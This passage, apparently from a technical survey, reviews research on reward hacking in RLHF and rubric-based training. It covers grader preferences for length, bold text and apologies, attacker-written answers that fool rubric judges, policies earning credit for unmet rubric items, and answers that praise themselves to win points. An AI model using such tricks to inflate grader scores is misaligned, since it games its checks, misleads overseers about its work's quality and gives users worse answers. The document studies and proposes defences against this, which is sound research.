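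Judges asked which of two answers is safer tend to favor apologetic wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond to the start of an answer, leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, the apology precedes a set of tweets promoting the conspiracy theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. The correct verdict was a tie because both versions contained the same material, but nine of the 11 judges favored the apologetic one. Among those nine, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 39 to 97 percentage points, with the largest gap for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

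The effect was much smaller when the answers also differed in other ways. In a second test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate moved by no more than 15 points. Pairs of near-identical answers can make a grader's bias look stronger than it would be in ordinary comparisons, and this may also be true of the other edited pairs in this section. The answers in a GRPO group usually differ in many ways at once, so a small preference would affect fewer rankings, though it could still add up over thousands of updates.

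Apologizing and expressing uncertainty are different, so a grader could reward one and penalize the other without contradiction. But a training score that adds a safety component to a general reward model may give the policy conflicting incentives about wording.

### Answers written to fool a rubric judge

In the edited-answer tests, a researcher chooses one feature to vary. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) instead had a language model search for weaknesses in reusable rubric criteria, which are meant to apply to many prompts. This model, the attacker, read a criterion and wrote an answer meant to score well on it while violating its purpose. A second model, the judge, scored the answer from 0 to 10. A third, the verifier, decided whether the answer was an exploit without seeing the score or the attacker's strategy. An attack succeeded if the judge gave at least 7 and the verifier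 confirmed the exploit.

The paper illustrates the problem using the example of a shop that allows 30 days to return electronics. A judge told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may still give a high score to a fluent answer with the wrong limit of 60 days.

Roy and colleagues attacked rubrics from six sources, most of which had derived their criteria from human preference data. The success rate ranged from about 30% to 52%. Auto-Rubric, the hardest source to fool, had criteria that applied to only 3% of prompts in one dataset, which limits their use. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how well a rubric resisted attack. The source that was easiest to fool had the second-highest agreement, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest. Three judges can agree on a score because they all misread the criterion in the same way.

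Roy and colleagues lowered the success rate by rewriting the criteria in the rubrics they had derived themselves. They added clauses stating what not to reward, caps on the score and clearer limits on when a criterion applies. The rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement between judges, and to 29.9% when they allowed agreement to fall further. Over-crediting therefore depends partly on how a criterion is worded, even when the judge stays the same.

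The absolute rates are less certain than the improvement. When three people checked the verifier's work, a majority vote confirmed 72.7% of the exploits it had flagged. If that share held throughout, the original 46.4% would be closer to 34%, although the verifier may have missed other exploits and a stronger attacker might find more. The attacker also had the advantage of reading the criterion, whereas a policy in training usually sees only the prompt and has to learn what the judge will accept from the scores it receives.

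## Training experiments on length and formatting

Tests on edited answers show which features a grader rewards, but researchers have to train a policy and examine its outputs to find out whether it learns to produce those features. Much of this work concerns length, which is easy to measure and usually grows when developers train a model to be helpful.

### How much of the reward came from writing more

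In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being instructed to be unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then optimized a policy against it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and compares each answer's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

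Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward rose as well. To see how much of that rise came from length, the researchers sorted the answers into ranges 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each range:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar R_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar R_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

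Here $\bar R_b$ is the average reward in range $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in that range from both models, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a policy wrote longer answers but scored no better than before at any given length, the non-length gain would be zero.

Gains not due to length made up about 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the trained policy's answers were so much longer than the starting model's that few length ranges contained answers from both. With a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the lengths closer together, the share on WebGPT was 15%. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the limit of 256 tokens, so the policy could gain less by writing longer answers.

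These shares describe where the reward model's points came from. They don't show that the answers got worse, and some clearly got better. When a WebGPT question asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then explained in a long paragraph why a magnet would not help with the other mixtures.

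### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next threw the reward model away and paid the policy only for approaching a target length $L$:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The researchers set the target length at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each set of answers with the starting model's. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses.

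| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models, but length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 18 tokens more than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers gave even longer outputs and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers.

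The WebGPT results also suggest that most of the extra text in the ordinary run was wasted. Answers from that run were almost twice as long as those from the length-only run, but their win rate was only two percentage points higher.

A length target is a simple format constraint that a program can check by counting tokens exactly, so the policy has no grading errors to exploit. The policy could still neglect the question, because this reward does not depend on what the answer says, but according to the simulated judges it did not. Even without the KL penalty, the length-only policies did no worse than the starting model, though on WebGPT and RLCD they did not do significantly better. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favor longer answers, so the true results could be somewhat worse.

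A policy may have to give up more to meet a constraint that competes with the task, as the token limit did on the AIME problems in Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs. That policy had to cut reasoning to stay under the limit, whereas the WebGPT and RLCD policies only had to add text.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

A policy can learn to write long answers from human comparisons that favor length only slightly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied two sets of such comparisons. In HH, Anthropic's collection of conversations ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, the preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The policies they trained on these comparisons wrote answers about twice as long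 as those in the data.

They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The policy learns from the pairs directly, and its own probabilities define an implicit reward:

$$\text{implicit reward} = \beta\,\bigl[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. The coefficient $\beta$ acts as it does in a KL penalty, and smaller values gave longer answers. The policy extrapolated well beyond the lengths typical of the data, so removing the reward model does not stop the policy from exploiting length.

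Singhal and colleagues found a possible explanation when they tracked their reward models over several passes through the training data. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero, so the model never learned to tell the answers apart. The pairs it ranked correctly and confidently were mostly those where the longer answer was preferred, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. A reward model that has learned little else can rely heavily on a rule that is right only slightly more than half the time. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would have been right on 55.7% of pairs, and the trained reward model was right on only 61.5%.

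Changing the training data sometimes helped a lot. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs from the Stack dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The new reward model was less accurate (61.9% instead of 70%), but the policy trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the same change barely affected the correlation between length and reward, and the policy lost to the ordinary one.

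Whether a component favors longer or shorter answers also depends on what it measures. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, it gave shorter answers slightly higher scores, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. A short reply, or a refusal, gives a model fewer chances to write something harmful. A reward that adds a helpfulness score to a safety score may therefore put opposing pressures on length.

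### Whether the extra length made answers worse

The clearest case of harm comes from summaries, where brevity is part of the task. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained one TL;DR policy with a KL penalty and another without. The average summary length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy with the penalty had a win rate of 58% and the other 42%, probably from a direct comparison, since the figures add up to 100. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, which makes this result stronger evidence against the longer summaries. But removing the penalty also lets a policy change in ways other than length, so length may not account for the whole loss.

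A second experiment in that paper isolates length better. Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together, the larger of which was meant to learn what people valued. The smaller received inputs blurred with random noise, which hid most of the meaning and left it to learn crude features such as length. They trained policies on each reward model alone. On prompts from a public version of the HH data, the policy trained on the small model's scores wrote answers about a third longer than the starting model's. Four reward models scored it higher than any other policy built on the same starting model. A fifth, based on the older GPT-J, scored it at 0.152, below the starting model's 0.193. This comes close to component exploitation, but the independent measure is itself a reward model and nobody knows exactly what the small model had learned.

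Human raters also compared the policies on HH, where ordinary PPO had increased the average length of one model's answers from 513 to 689. The policy trained with the larger, corrected reward model averaged 586. Counting ties as half a win, it beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57.5% of human comparisons and the starting model in 54.2%. Its win rate was also higher against the ordinary PPO policy than against the starting model when GPT-4 and a set of simulated annotators judged the answers. Ordinary PPO may therefore have made the answers slightly worse overall, but the evidence is weak because Shen and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between ordinary PPO and the starting model, and the differences are two to three points on a limited sample.

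Because longer answers are sometimes better, Park and colleagues compared policies at the same average length. They added a term to DPO that reduces how much the policy learns from a pair when the longer answer won. Some of these runs matched the average length of ordinary DPO runs that were held closer to the starting model, but their win rates were nearly 20 points higher on HH and nearly 15 points higher on TL;DR. GPT-4 compared both sets of answers with the preferred answers from the data. The better runs had also drifted further from the starting model, so a policy can evidently change a great deal and improve without writing longer answers.

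Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built the separation into the reward model. Their model reads an answer once and produces two scores, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, while an additional loss pushes the scores apart:

$$\left|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\right| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

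The correlation between *ODIN*'s quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But removing the correlation did not enable the model to reliably recognize when a shorter answer was better. When people had preferred the shorter answer, *ODIN* agreed with them 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model and 50% for random guessing.

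Eight college students compared answers from *ODIN* policies with answers of similar length from policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* answers at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin at the longer ones.

Comparisons at equal length, like this one and Park and colleagues', show that ordinary training produces answers that could have been better at the same length. They provide little evidence about whether ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the policies trained on the ordinary reward model in *ODIN* scored about the same as the starting model or slightly better, so there was no sign of a general decline.

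### Where the length effect stands now

Most of these experiments used models that are now old and small. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, started from newer ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, but trained them as reward models on the HH data. These reward models also favored longer answers. The reward rose steadily with length for short answers, leveled off for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. A policy that writes briefly would therefore have a strong incentive to write longer answers, and the incentive would weaken as its answers grew. Because the relationship between length and reward is not linear, a fixed penalty per token cannot match it.

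More recent reward models with better-curated data show a weaker correlation between length and reward. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, while Fein and colleagues found an average of 0.10 in 2026. The prompts and models differ, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. Together with Zhao and colleagues' result, these figures suggest that the preference data matters more than the age of the underlying model, and that developers who reuse old comparisons should expect reward to correlate strongly with length again.

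Responses still grew longer during training in the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The policies seem to write more because each extra passage can satisfy another item, which differs from the effect of a reward model that scores long answers higher.

### Which formatting graders favor

Markup can raise a score without adding any words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a particular pattern, removed only that pattern, and asked graders to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. An indifferent grader would choose the formatted version half the time. These are the results for four of their graders, in percent, with ties counting as half:

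| Grader | Bold | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (language-model judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 70.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 |

All four evaluators strongly favored bold text but differed on most other formatting. FsfairX's bias against emojis was about as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward them. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, was close to neutral on lists and emojis but scored the bold version higher almost every time. Splitting its reward into components therefore did not prevent a bias toward bold text, which none of the components was supposed to measure.

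This design holds the content fixed, but it cannot show whether the preference is a mistake. Headings and lists help people find things, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' human raters also favored lists. Zhang and colleagues found signs of a similar preference among people in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. The preferred answers contained more bold text and lists, but not more links or emojis. These votes are weaker evidence than the edited pairs because the Arena answers also differed in many other ways.

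Formatting can also outweigh a difference in substance. In one of the paper's examples, two solutions calculate the same length for a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the second, which had more careful notation, but switched to the first after the researchers put some of the first solution's phrases in bold.

### How little data it takes

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately induced a preference for formatting. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed the pairs containing the formatting pattern being tested. A reward model trained on the rest chose the list version of an answer 51% of the time and the bold version 57.5%. They then added a few pairs that ranked the formatted version of an answer above the plain one.

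| Share of added pairs | Chooses the list version | Chooses the bold version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The base collection had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Adding that many was enough to make a grader with no preference about lists choose lists seven times out of ten. The added pairs were unusually effective because the two answers in each differed only in formatting and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. A hundred ordinary pairs that happened to favor lists would presumably have much less effect.

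But ordinary data contains far more than a hundred such examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all of UltraFeedback, it chose bold versions 89% of the time and list versions 92.5% of the time, stronger preferences than most of the planted ones.

### How training amplifies formatting

A grader with such a preference changes what the policy writes, and the size of the change depends on the method. Best-of-n had a modest effect when Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with planted preferences for both bold text and lists to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B-it. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-n can only choose from what the model already writes, and this model already used a lot of formatting.

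The training experiments used a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. In ordinary DPO, the policy answers all the prompts in a single round, the reward model picks the best and worst answers to each, and the policy is trained on those pairs. In iterative DPO, the policy answers a third of the prompts and is trained on the resulting pairs before it answers the next third. The number of prompts is the same, but the later pairs reflect habits the policy has just acquired.

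| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO in one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

One round of DPO made bold text about ten times as common, and three rounds made it about seventy times as common. This difference fits the spread-based explanation of GRPO. A feature that appears in one answer out of 250 can rarely decide a comparison, but once the policy has started using it, many pairs contain it in only one answer. PPO, which also generates new answers throughout training, produced nearly as large an increase.

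Heavy use of bold text also appeared without planted preferences. The paper lists a public model from the RLHFlow project that was trained with iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. This public model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the planted experiment.

### Whether heavier formatting made answers worse

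The scores that Zhang and colleagues report show no clear decline. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.2% for the starting model to 33.1% after iterative DPO. That rise probably overstates the improvement, since the correction covers length but not bold text or lists, both of which GPT-4 Turbo favored in the edited pairs.

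Formatting is less able to raise scores on mathematics and programming tests, because they check the result. After iterative DPO, scores rose from 76.9 to 80.5 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 30.0 to 30.7 on the harder MATH benchmark, and fell from 63.4 to 62.8 on the programming tasks of HumanEval. The only notable drop was on GSM8K after PPO, from 76.9 to 73.6. Bold text is an unlikely cause, because a public PPO model trained from the same starting point dropped to 74.1 while using bold text in only 7.9% of its answers.

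These runs meet at most the first two conditions of the test for component exploitation. Formatting rose under a grader that rewarded it, but the measures of quality held steady or improved. However, bullet points don't affect whether a sum is correct, and no human judges compared the policies' everyday answers with the starting model's. So a reply that breaks a simple explanation into fragments could annoy readers without affecting any score in the paper.

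Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can be trained without the preference for bold text and lists. They adapted the two-score design from *ODIN*, replacing length with the number of bold words and list markers, which a program can count exactly. Bold text is rare, so many training batches contained none, and the correlation in the loss became unstable. They mostly fixed this by grouping the pairs that contained the pattern and skipping the loss for batches without it. The corrected reward model chose bold versions 50.5% of the time and list versions 53%, compared with 89% and 92.5% before the correction.

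Its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models identify the better answer, rose from 85.1% to 89.7% in the reasoning category and hardly changed in the other three. For this comparison, the researchers had removed pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so a preference for formatting could not raise either reward model's score. The simpler remedy of deleting every pair that contained formatting removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

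## Training experiments in which rubric items are credited without being met

A grader can wrongly credit a rubric item even when the item requires a specific claim, which length and formatting alone should not satisfy. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric contained the item "explains that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin". A careless grader doing something close to keyword matching may mark the item as met because the answer says "bleeding is an important consideration with blood thinners", although the answer never says what ibuprofen does.

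In its crudest form, this error can occur even when the grader is a simple program that counts words. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give two hypothetical examples in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. In the first, the user wants a one-sentence restaurant review containing "delicious" at least five times, and the answer simply repeats the word dozens of times. In the second, the user wants a short company description that uses "innovation" at least three times, and the answer does so while reporting that the products break and the customers leave. Both answers pass the count, but the examples are illustrations and do not show that a policy learned either trick. Zhou and colleagues expect a rubric's other items, such as coherence and helpfulness, to penalize both answers.

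That only works if the grader applies the items correctly, and a case study in the same paper suggests that graders can be lenient. A user who vomits after every attempt to eat asks how to stop the nausea. One item, worth 8 points, is "Recommends calling emergency services or going to the hospital immediately." The untrained model's answer recommends calling emergency services if the problem continues for another day or two. The published scoring gives it all 8 points, which seems inconsistent with the word "immediately".

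### Measuring false credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether training makes it more common for rubric items to be credited without being met. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt without seeing the rubric.

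Each domain had two policy training runs, which differed only in the training grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All five models received the same grading instructions, including a rule that an item with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies every part.

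Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and looked at the items that the training grader had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in R_t} w_j}{\sum_{j \in C_t} w_j}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of items, across all test prompts, that the training grader marks as met at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one. $R_t$ contains the items in $C_t$ that all three panel members mark as unmet, and $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$.

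Suppose the training grader newly credits three items in the ibuprofen rubric: the mechanism (2 points), the warning signs (2) and the headings (1). If all three panel members reject the warning signs and accept the rest, the exploitation rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If at least one of them accepts the warning signs, the rate is zero, because the measure doesn't count an item as exploited when the panel is divided on it.

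| Domain and training grader | Items wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | stays between 19% and 28% |

The middle column comes from a separate test on the starting model's answers, with the panel's majority vote as the standard.

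Much of the 39% starting level in medicine probably comes from ordinary grading errors rather than learning. The panel credited the untrained model with only about a quarter of the available points, so a grader that wrongly credited a tenth of all items would be wrong in roughly a third of the cases where it gave credit. The rise to 65% is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the grader.

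GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing after the panel's score had leveled off, so false credit must have been growing in absolute terms. The rising rate therefore cannot be explained only by real improvements becoming rarer.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

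### How much the false credit cost

Even with the weak grader, training at first improved the policies, as measured by the panel's rubric scores. In medicine, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then fell slightly to 0.35. Both policies ended with higher panel scores than they started with, but judges who did not see the rubrics preferred the untrained model.

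The two medical runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the earlier gain, but it is about a fifth according to their published scores. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader, the score reached 0.319 and barely declined. From step 200 onward, then, the training score of the run with the weak grader rose while its HealthBench score fell. Each run was done only once, so differences this small could partly be luck.

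The two training graders differed by only four to six points when tested against expert judgments, but the final exploitation rates differed by more than 40 points. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with those of medical and science experts. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1.

One reason is that accuracy tests usually treat wrongly rejecting an item and wrongly crediting one as equal errors, but the two affect training differently. If a grader wrongly rejects an item, the policy loses some reward for a good answer. If it wrongly credits one, GRPO makes that kind of answer more likely, so the error occurs more often. GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by wrongly crediting items, especially in science, where it wrongly credited 19.8% of items and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

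The expert comparison also makes the results for the strong grader harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The panel was probably right more often than not, because training tends to favor answers on which the training grader is too generous, but nobody checked these cases by hand.

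### How accurate a grader needs to be

Zhou and colleagues compared a wider range of graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with a method that shows the policy some rubric items early in training and gradually removes them. They measured each grader's agreement with experts on 940 items using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 then graded the trained policies on 500 HealthBench conversations. Before this training, the model scored 23.4.

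| Training grader | Agreement with experts (kappa) | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 56.6 |

Training with even the least accurate grader, which was the same model as the untrained policy, nearly doubled the score. More accurate graders helped more, but beyond a certain point extra accuracy made almost no difference. Two graders with the same kappa of 0.74 still produced policies that scored almost eight points apart. Kappa measures agreement on a fixed set of answers, so it evidently leaves out some property of the grader that matters in training, perhaps the balance between generous and strict errors, or how easily a policy can trigger them.

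In ordinary rubric training without the early hints, adding vague or subjective items lowered the final HealthBench score from 52.0 to 43.7, and deleting half the items at random lowered it to 43.2. Vague items are easier to over-credit, but they could also have lowered the score by adding noise to the reward.

### What the grader gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases from their four main runs in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence about the error. The researchers grouped these sentences into types, and a smaller model assigned each case to a type. The items and answers below are invented examples of the main types.

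| Type of error | Share of cases | Item | Answer wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound item | 36.0% | Advises against the combination and tells the user to contact the prescriber | "Avoid taking these together." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining | "Take ibuprofen with food." |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | States that warfarin works by blocking the effect of vitamin K | "Warfarin affects how your blood clots." |

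In nearly all the errors on compound items, the grader credited an answer that met only one of two required conditions (32.9% of all cases). The rest involved incomplete lists, such as two warning signs where the item required three. These errors occurred even though the grading instructions forbade partial credit. The instructions made an exception for items that introduce examples with "such as" or "including", where one example is enough. If an item used "including" to introduce a complete list, this exception could lead a grader to credit an incomplete answer.

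The grader credits unstated content in two ways. In 17.9% of cases, it infers a claim from advice that would make sense if the claim were true, as with the claim about the stomach in the table. In 16.6%, the answer makes the main claim but leaves out a reason or qualification that the item requires. The eight points for the vomiting patient resemble the second kind, since the answer recommended emergency care but left out the urgency.

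The third type, imprecise matching, includes the keyword matching described at the start. In 21.1% of all cases, the grader checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. For example, one item in the medical rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader that matches topics might accept an answer that says only that pregnancy changes the blood in many ways. In the remaining cases of imprecise matching, the grader accepted a related but different idea. That can be dangerous. If an item requires acetaminophen as the safer painkiller and the answer suggests naproxen, a grader looking for "another common painkiller" would credit a drug that also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin.

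Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the rubric items for 500 medical prompts and found that specific statements, like the one about plasma volume, carried 49.4% of the weight, while items that only required mentioning a topic carried 3.3%. If a grader credits the specific statements whenever an answer mentions their topic, the answer can earn about half the rubric's weight just by bringing up the right subjects.

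Hiding the rubric also gives the policy an incentive to write long answers that cover every likely topic, especially if the grader will accept a mention of the topic in place of the required claim. When the researchers put the rubric in the prompt, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, so the model could evidently write most of the required content when the prompt specified it. Without the rubric, none of the reported panel scores for policies trained with the weak grader exceeded 0.38. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B.

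GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed over training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic limitation in how models apply rubrics. The mix may also be similar because all four runs used rubrics from the same collection. If many items have two parts, any grader will make many of its errors on the second part. The categories also overlap, since a missing reason could count as half of a compound item or as missing support, so the exact shares depend on how the classifying model classified such cases.

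### Noticing the problem without a panel

Running three frontier models on every item is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the same answers were when the prompt contained only the user's question. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, is:

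$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\ell^{\text{question only}} - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, since the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to produce similar answers without seeing the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training score was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it could not be used to detect this peak. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to find which items the grader was crediting by mistake.

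The method depends on the policy still writing good answers when it can see the rubric. The researchers checked this for both runs that used the weak grader, and the panel's scores for those answers stayed high throughout.

### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also earn credit for rubric items by claiming to have met them. For example, an answer to the ibuprofen question might end with "This response covers the mechanism and all major warning signs." The sentence gives the patient no information, but a grader might accept it as evidence that the items were met. Mahmoud and colleagues mention an early report of this behavior in *AdvancedIF* (2025), in which He and colleagues used rubric rewards to train models to follow instructions. Some of the models added long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the graders. He and colleagues then added items that penalized such tricks.

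*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) as one of several reports of self-praise, flattery and padding in rubric training. These reports come from ordinary training runs, where a grader may have many preferences at once and nobody knows when the policy found one of them.

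To study this under control, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment with a known flaw in the reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the reward adds a bonus if the feature is present:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers use the clean score to see whether the policy is improving or only collecting the bonus. The clean score contains no planted bonus, but the first judge may still have biases. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

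They trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, to follow instructions and to answer HealthBench's medical questions. For each task, they planted four preferences in separate runs: for particular words, a polite closing, a fixed format and self-praise. The policy learned to exploit six of the eight, but not the preference for polite closings in instruction following or the one for the fixed format in medicine.

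| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Words related to "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Polite closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
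| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The benchmarks were IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and HealthBench. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted preference raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

In the instruction task, all three runs with exploited preferences left the model worse than it was before training, as did the medical run with the self-praise preference. These four runs are clear cases of component exploitation. The other two medical runs with planted preferences still improved on the untrained model, but by less than the run without one.

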